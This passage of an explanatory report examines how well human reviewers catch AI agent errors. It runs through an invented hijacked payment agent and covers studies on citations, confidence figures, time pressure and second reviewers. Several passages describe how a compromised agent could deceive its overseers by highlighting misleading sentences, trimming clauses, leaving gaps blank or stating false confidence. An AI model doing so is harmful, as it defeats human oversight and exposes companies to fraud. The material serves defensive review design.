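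Content credentials address a different worry, that someone has faked or altered a file. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. That record can be accurate even when the content is false, for example when a fraudster uses such a camera to photograph a forged bank letter. A missing credential proves little, because many genuine files have none.

### Citations raise trust, but few people check them

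In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations raised trust no more than one did.

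Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. This probably overstates how often participants read a source, because a "check" meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address. The chatbot also wrote each answer before software searched Google for related pages to cite, so the cited pages weren't the sources of the answers.

According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the results are less clear. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Those who checked random citations reported average trust of 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it can't show whether checking helped anyone spot a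 wrong answer.

People also seem to be poor judges of when to check. In *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of workplace chatbots, participants checked less when a question felt simple, but they often misjudged which questions were simple. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had tried a literature-review tool that requires human approval at key stages. About 35% reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking, though they had used the tool for only about 15 minutes and the survey didn't record what they checked.

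### Explanations make wrong answers persuasive too

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can spot an AI's bad answers by reading the reasons given for them. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

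On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score reached 89%, and those who saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%. Explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did in any of the three tasks, even when a person wrote the explanations. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. On book reviews, though, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to see.

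Some reviews caused the same problem as the contract. They opened with praise but ended with criticism, so people could easily stop reading too soon if the screen highlighted only the praise. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried highlighting the strongest positive and negative words whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

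### A clearer record of an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied activity records in Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its standard display lists each step with screenshots and summaries. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, a participant believed a record listing three items added to a shopping cart that contained only two.

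The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did worst because they often accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable, even though an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan.

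For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
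| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or only two more correct judgements out of 48, and both came from people rejecting fewer right answers. People caught no more errors with the new display, but those who caught one took about 230 seconds instead of 271.

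The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a company could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new display, that difference disappeared. A study of 12 people can't establish how large the effect is, but the checklist is a plausible cause. The researchers prepared it by hand based on the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

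### When a display makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, rather than simply ignoring evidence. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them little reason to check.

Researchers tested whether explanations help people catch AI errors, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI recommended one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but had no clear effect in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help,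 because following them took too much work. In a small test with 15 people, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced errors.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, applied a similar idea to 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In three others, they also did better together, with or without explanations. In the remaining 21, they did not. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after these studies had reported their results, which may make the pattern look clearer than it is.

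They also explain why the same kind of highlight can work for one question and fail for another. One sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but a sentence praising a film's special effects isn't enough to show that the whole review is positive. Northgate's contract is more like the film review, because a clause that permits something may be limited by an exception elsewhere in the contract.

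In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, e × d × L > c, a display can reduce c, the cost of the check, but it can also reduce d, the chance that the check catches an error. Suppose the agent misreads a contract once in 200 payments and each such mistake costs $5,000. These figures and the others here are illustrative.

| What the clerk reads | Cost of reading | Errors caught | Average net saving per payment |
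|---|---|---|---|
| The whole contract | $20.00 | 95% | $3.75 |
| The highlighted sentence | $0.50 | 40% | $9.50 |
| The highlighted sentence and the next one | $1.00 | 80% | $19.00 |

A sensible clerk would check only the highlighted sentence rather than the whole contract, even though this catches just 40% of the errors. Checking the next sentence too costs 50 cents and doubles the number caught. If a hijacked agent chooses which sentence to highlight, the clerk who checks only that sentence could catch no errors at all.

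The maze experiments can't show how serious this is, because every wrong explanation described a path that visibly crossed a wall. But an agent can support a wrong claim with a passage that looks sound.

### A test with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it used explanations from a real language model. In the study, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

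Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate in their diagnoses than those who worked without AI. Seeing only the diagnosis added 5.0 points and seeing the list added 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors.

Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis, but 80.0% with the list. The list may have discouraged them from considering anything it left out. The reasoning apparently did not help them reject wrong advice any more than the bare diagnosis did, although the model was not wrong on exactly the same cases in each format.

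Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75% without it. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. It still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted statistically for the model's correctness. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. That is useful when the model alone outperforms them, as it did here, but a security control has to stop bad advice.

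### Links to legal documents

Source links have worked better in legal work that requires a lot of searching. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against a defendant who had not responded to the lawsuit. The AI's recommendations came with quotes and tables from the case files. For requirements that took extensive searching, the assistance reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. This fits the verification-cost account, since a quote saves the most work when the relevant page is hard to find.

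In *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people without legal training read two 14-page court judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and the other through summaries and diagrams linked to the original text. With the linked summaries and diagrams, they took 10.4 minutes instead of 14.7 and rated their own understanding at 5.45 out of 7 instead of 3.95. Their comprehension test scores were also higher, at 8.81 out of 10 instead of 7.75, but this difference could be due to chance.

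A study of 16 people can easily miss a modest improvement, so the readers may have understood more. But the researchers had checked the summaries and links beforehand, so the readers had no planted errors to find. The study shows that links can make reading faster, but it doesn't show that they help people catch a misleading summary.

### What the clerk should see

A useful display should show exactly where the evidence for each part of a claim is. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated source passages for AI answers. They found long passages hard to use, and one said that highlighting sentences and matching them to parts of the answer helped a lot. The display should also show the surrounding text, including any exceptions or definitions the passage relies on.

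The clerk also needs to know what has changed in the source since the quoted version. An exact quotation can come from a version that the publisher has since corrected, and *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) documents this problem in EU law, Internet standards and retracted science. Lawyers interviewed for *Lexplorer* (2026) wanted to see a document's history and the differences between versions.

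Gaps need to be just as visible. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The screen should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never ran. For Northgate, the display might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Contract of 4 March 2024, clause 14.2, page 22 |
| Text | "The Supplier may change its bank details by email. No change takes effect until the Buyer has confirmed it by telephone." |
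| Later changes | Clause 14.2 unchanged; new telephone number for Northgate agreed on 2 June 2025 |
| Gaps | Call log searched, no call to Northgate found; supplier record not opened |

The software that stores the contract should copy the text and the later changes, and the action log should supply the gaps. Otherwise a hijacked agent could trim the second sentence or leave the last line blank. The agent would still choose which clause to cite, so an exception on another page could stay hidden.

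Software could look for such problems and direct the clerk to them. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a system designed to guide people to the parts of a summary most likely to be wrong, which citations alone don't reveal. But the software has to find the right passages. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 of 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of alerts, about 41% were correct, and a clerk would have to investigate the false alarms too.

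## Does showing uncertainty help reviewers know when to doubt?

A clerk who can't investigate every payment could start with the ones the agent gives the lowest confidence figures. Most language models will produce such a figure if asked, so the approval screen could show "95% confident" beside the Northgate payment. But even if the agent's figures are accurate on average, the figure for this payment can still be badly wrong.

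### What an accurate figure can hide

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The agent in this invented example is perfectly calibrated.

| Stated confidence | Payments | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 payments in the last row go to suppliers with a new bank account, and only four of them are correct. The other 960 include 946 correct payments, so 95% of the row is still correct. A clerk who checks everything below 95% will examine 300 payments and can find 80 errors. That leaves 50 errors, 36 of them in payments to new accounts.

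The usual measure of calibration wouldn't reveal this. Expected calibration error sorts cases into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b and N is the total. For this agent the error is zero. It would also be zero for an agent that gave all 1,300 payments a confidence of 90%, because 1,170 of them are correct, but those identical scores wouldn't help the clerk choose which payments to check. The AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

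How well a real model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the type of question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The worst performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on puzzles about moving objects and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. An average over all four question types would hide that difference.

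Newer models were still overconfident when they had to find the evidence themselves. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Luis Sánchez, 2026) gave models from six laboratories 41 finance questions, three times each, with the relevant documents buried among irrelevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98%, but only 81% of them were right. The gap was smaller for Anthropic's Fable 5, whose answers in the same confidence range averaged 94% confidence and were right 89% of the time.

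A reviewer who checked only the answers with a confidence figure below 90% would have examined five of GPT-5.6-sol's answers and caught four of its 26 errors. With Fable 5, the same reviewer would have checked 37 answers and caught 14 of the 23 errors that came with a confidence figure.

The true gaps are probably smaller, because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong over details such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the answers originally graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80% or more. Under a provisional regrading, about 50% of wrong answers did.

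A single figure also combines two kinds of doubt that call for different responses. The agent could state 60% because it compared Northgate's account numbers but couldn't read a digit, in which case the clerk should look at the digit. It could also state 60% because it never opened the supplier record, in which case the clerk should open it. An agent that skipped the comparison could even state 95% and be calibrated, because about 95% of payments are fine. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual calibration measures miss failures in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help.

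### What people do with expressed doubt

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence figures they had checked for accuracy. They asked 72 people to predict from eight facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, then chose between it and an AI model's. Half of them also learned how many times out of ten the model was correct for similar people.

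Those who saw this figure chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The figure led people to trust the model in the right cases but did not make their final predictions more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate even where it was least confident. Someone who doubted the model on a hard case had nothing better to rely on, whereas a clerk who doubts the agent can phone Northgate.

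Doubt expressed in words did improve decisions in the experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two of those groups, half of the AI's answers began with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

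| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only for first-person doubt. But the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first person works better.

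The researchers added the doubtful phrases at random, so answers with them were no more likely to be wrong, and participants could not use them to tell which answers to reject. The phrases made participants more careful, which helped because the AI was wrong so often. In the first-person group, for example, participants used their own internet searches for 34% of decisions on answers with doubtful phrases, compared with 23% on the others. With an agent that is right 99% of the time, the same extra care would mostly slow reviewers down.

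A model's output may also leave out useful information about its uncertainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read models' explanations and estimate how likely the answers were to be correct. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the standard explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

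Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was not meaningfully different with long explanations (0.54) than with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. An agent that writes three paragraphs about a payment may therefore reassure the clerk more than one that writes a single sentence, even if the extra text contains no evidence.

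Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates improved, but their own answers did not. As in the income experiment, most didn't know enough to find a better answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, so the gap may be different today.

### Who controls the figure?

All of these experiments used systems that nobody had tampered with. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a language model's stated confidence is just more generated text. An attacker who can make the agent write "bank details verified" may also be able to make it write "99% confident".

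*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that hostile inputs could change models' stated confidence, and that common defences were mostly ineffective or made things worse. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could make wrong answers look more certain than right ones without changing the answers, and that a separate checking model helped only until the attacker could reach it too.

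In *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), models showed higher measured uncertainty than usual when an attacker had steered them into wrong answers. But a subtle instruction raised it less than a blunt one, so low uncertainty can't rule out tampering. An attacker might also want the agent to express doubt. If it flagged 30 harmless payments as uncertain and expressed confidence that a fraudulent one was legitimate, the clerk would spend time checking the wrong payments.

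The company can get its measure of doubt from somewhere other than the agent.

| Source of the figure | What it can show | How an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | Doubts about this particular payment | Make the agent state high confidence |
| Past error rates, calculated outside the agent | How often similar payments were wrong | Make the payment look like a safer type, or use a new method |
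| Disagreement between separate systems | That at least one of them is wrong | Mislead both with the same email |

Past error rates would have exposed the problem in the invented example. Software that tracked payments to new accounts separately could have shown the clerk that only four of the last 40 were correct. The software would have to check the supplier record and the invoice for a change of account, because a hijacked agent could report that nothing had changed. The company also has to find out eventually which payments were wrong, and it may never detect a clever fraud.

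Checking whether models disagree requires no such history, but different models often fail on the same cases. In Sánchez's audit, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the regrading. Sánchez doesn't treat either number as a reliable estimate, but they illustrate the problem. If two models were each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. With correlations of 0.21 to 0.43, both would be wrong in about 1.2% to 2.3%. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, and an attacker can weaken it further by sending both models the same false invoice.

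People can partly learn to correct for a misleading confidence figure when they get immediate feedback. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right using only its confidence, and got immediate feedback after each of 50 rounds. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds. The Northgate clerk gets no such immediate feedback, and an attacker can reverse the signal for a single invoice.

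### Numbers, words and colours

People can interpret even an accurate confidence figure differently. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues found that some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A clerk who reads "95% confident" this way will check less. A line such as "correct in 95 of the last 100 payments of this type" would be harder to misread.

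Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a confidence level as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a phrase beside source icons. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The ratings differed by only 0.15 points, even though the percentages shown were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. The format also made little difference. But participants judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so people who use such a display at work might respond more strongly.

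Wording can have a much larger effect when people have to decide whether to use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

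Few designers would guess that "pretty sure" and "quite sure" differed so much. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, a company that lets its agent choose the wording gives the agent a lot of influence over the clerk's decision. A fixed set of phrases, each tied to a range of past error rates, would reduce that influence.

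There is less evidence about colour. In the earlier trial of traffic-light ratings for physicians, the benefit may have come from the other models' judgements rather than the colours. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting only the uncertain words in an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

### Warnings, blanks and unknowns

Designers also have to decide whether to mark every payment or only the doubtful ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and the software marks eight of them and 50 honest ones. A clerk who investigates all 58 will find nothing wrong 50 times and may start to ignore the warnings, as agent users may do with alerts that interrupt them.

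The 942 unmarked payments deserve some extra trust, because only about one in 470 is fraudulent, compared with one in 100 overall. But a clerk who assumes that someone has checked them all will trust them too much, and if an attacker can remove the mark, its absence is no reason for extra trust.

One participant in the medical experiment described this kind of trust: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The group results don't show that this trust did extra harm. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, participants were right 32.8% of the time if they had seen general doubt on other answers, 43.6% if they had seen first-person doubt, and 33.0% if their AI never expressed doubt. But each person answered only eight questions, which is little time to form a habit. Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw frequent first-person doubt were less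 willing to use the system, at 2.91 on a five-point scale instead of 3.25.

Marking every payment removes the ambiguity of a blank, but a column that nearly always reads "95%" soon becomes easy to ignore. It would be more useful to show the result of each important check as "matches", "differs" or "not checked". If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the designer has to put unchecked payments under one of them. Labelling them safe reassures the clerk without any check to support it, while labelling them unsafe makes payments with a known mismatch hard to spot among those with routine missing checks.

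The agent shouldn't choose between these labels. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that a language model has no natural way to abstain, because it is trained to continue the text. No model declined to answer in Sánchez's audit, but the test required an answer every time, so it can't show whether any would have declined if allowed. Software outside the agent can use the action log to set the "not checked" label, much as the monitor described earlier returned "unknown" when its record was incomplete.

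The label also has to change what happens to the payment. If clerks routinely approve payments marked "not checked", a fraudster can stop the comparison from running instead of faking a match. The payment software should hold Northgate's $18,400 until someone has opened the supplier record.

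## Do more time, an earlier judgement or a second reviewer help?

A clerk can approve the Northgate payment in a few seconds with one click. Challenging it can take an hour, because the clerk has to open the supplier record, compare the account numbers, find a telephone number in the original contract and call Northgate, and may have to wait for someone to call back. The clerk may then have to explain to a manager why the supplier is still waiting for its money.

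Suppose a company has 1,000 payments to review each day, and each reviewer can spend six hours a day on them. At ten seconds per payment, the work takes about 2.8 hours, so one person can do it. At five minutes per payment, it takes about 83 hours, and the company needs 14 people. A manager who hires only one reviewer leaves about 22 seconds for each payment, which rules out most challenges.

### What a few extra seconds can do

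Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, beside an AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, then reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points for the 15 extra seconds.

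Participants disagreed with about 10% of the AI's other predictions however long they had, so the extra time didn't make them more likely to disagree in general. But about a quarter of those predictions were wrong too, so time seems to have helped mainly with errors that people knew enough to recognise.

In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some groups 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, people with this schedule were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who always had about 18 seconds. A group that had the varied schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high" reached 43.8%. No group saw the labels without the varied schedule, so the extra time may have contributed nothing. People who worked without the AI were right 61.8% of the time on the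 same students, so the extra time and labels together did not fully offset the harm of seeing a wrong prediction.

Time pressure makes people rely on the AI more. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some worked with timers on the screen. The AI's suggestion was wrong or second-best 40% of the time.

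| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong or second-best suggestion, AI's answer shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed a wrong or second-best suggestion, own answer given first | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, AI's answer shown first | 76 s | 41 s |
| Time per puzzle, own answer given first | 79 s | 55 s |

The timers did harm mostly when the AI was wrong, which is when review was supposed to help. A manager who looked only at speed and overall accuracy might miss this. People who saw the AI's answer first worked almost twice as fast with timers, and their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, because following the AI was usually right.

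Hurrying can also become a habit. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same people, who kept working quickly after the timers were turned off. Reviewers may therefore not slow down as soon as a company drops a daily quota.

### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. A program flagged claims in which the test or procedure did not match Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one of the doctors said that a batch of 50 takes 10 seconds.

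Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The doctors spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 denials, whereas five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and it is hard to see how anyone could exercise medical judgement at that speed. An average over batches doesn't show how long a doctor looked at any particular claim, and the documents don't show how many denials were wrong.

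If the former employees are right, giving the doctors five minutes per claim would also have achieved little by itself, because they would have spent it looking at a screen that didn't show the patient's file. Likewise, disabling an approval button for five minutes achieves nothing if the clerk has no other source to check.

A delay helps if the reviewer can use it to think about facts already on the screen, as Rastogi's participants could, or to look for more. It can also give new evidence time to arrive. For example, a company that holds every payment to a new account for three days gives the real Northgate a chance to answer a message sent to its old address.

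### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to have reviewers form their own view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Researchers call requirements like these "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think for themselves.

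| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs helped, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Across all meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%), which suggests that participants also rejected some good suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two.

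When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs that they trusted least, wanted to use least and found most difficult. Average preference was 3.62 out of 5 for forcing designs and 3.78 for the others, a small gap that could be chance. The gap was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most from the forcing designs. A company that lets its clerks vote on a review screen may therefore end up with the one that catches the fewest errors.

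Professionals may hold on to a first judgement too firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessment along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

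The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those in which they had disagreed with the AI. On the findings with the most reliable answers, they were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are imprecise because there were so few radiologists. Judging first didn't take longer, perhaps because they gave little attention to the AI's assessment when it appeared.

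A reviewer whom the AI can't easily sway has some value as a security control. But the AI alone was more accurate than either group, so the reviewers didn't benefit from much of its help. A company could instead send each disagreement to someone else, as the ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study did with its consensus meetings. The software would have to do this automatically, because Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who had judged before seeing the AI's output were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

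*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-review tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's. The demonstration used a simulated peer review and did not measure whether this helped reviewers catch more errors.

Reviewers can form a judgement before seeing the AI's output only if they have material to judge and a question to answer. A clerk can compare an invoice with the supplier record before seeing the agent's recommendation. But a lawyer who uses a summary because nobody has time to read 4,000 pages can't first form an independent view of those pages, and a view based on the summary will be affected by what it leaves out. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands has nothing to judge until the agent proposes one, but can decide in advance which files the task should involve and then compare each command with that list.

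### Two reviewers, one summary

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful payments. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of these payments. If they always miss the same payments, the pair still misses 20%, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful payments would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but the figure will often be closer to 20% if they read the same summary. Suppose the summary omits the crucial fact for 15% of harmful payments, so neither reviewer can catch those, and each overlooks another 5% through inattention. Their lapses seldom coincide, so together they miss about 15.3%. Even ten reviewers reading that summary could not get the rate below 15%. At Bybit, all three signers relied on the same altered page.

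Reviewers may also take less care when they share the work. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people who monitored an automated process with a partner checked it less than people who monitored it alone. This may explain why a second crew member didn't help in Skitka's flight simulator study. Another possible explanation is that both crew members relied on the same aid.

Even a little of this can cancel the benefit. In the example with the incomplete summary, if each reviewer's own miss rate rose from 20% to about 36%, the pair would again miss 20%, and the company would be paying two people for the result it used to get from one. A second reviewer also increases the number of harmless payments refused. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of them and either can stop a payment, together they stop almost 10%.

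In the Cigna case, an internal and an outside reviewer reached opposite conclusions about the same claim. A patient challenged Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test itself had revealed one. An outside doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid seven months after the test. One case can't show that outside reviewers generally do better. Few patients get that far; Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such denials.

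A company can make two reviewers more independent by giving them different work. One clerk could compare the account numbers while another calls the supplier, and neither would see the other's conclusion until both had finished. Each would also be accountable for a particular check, which may help, as accountability did in the experiments with students.

### A model as the second reviewer

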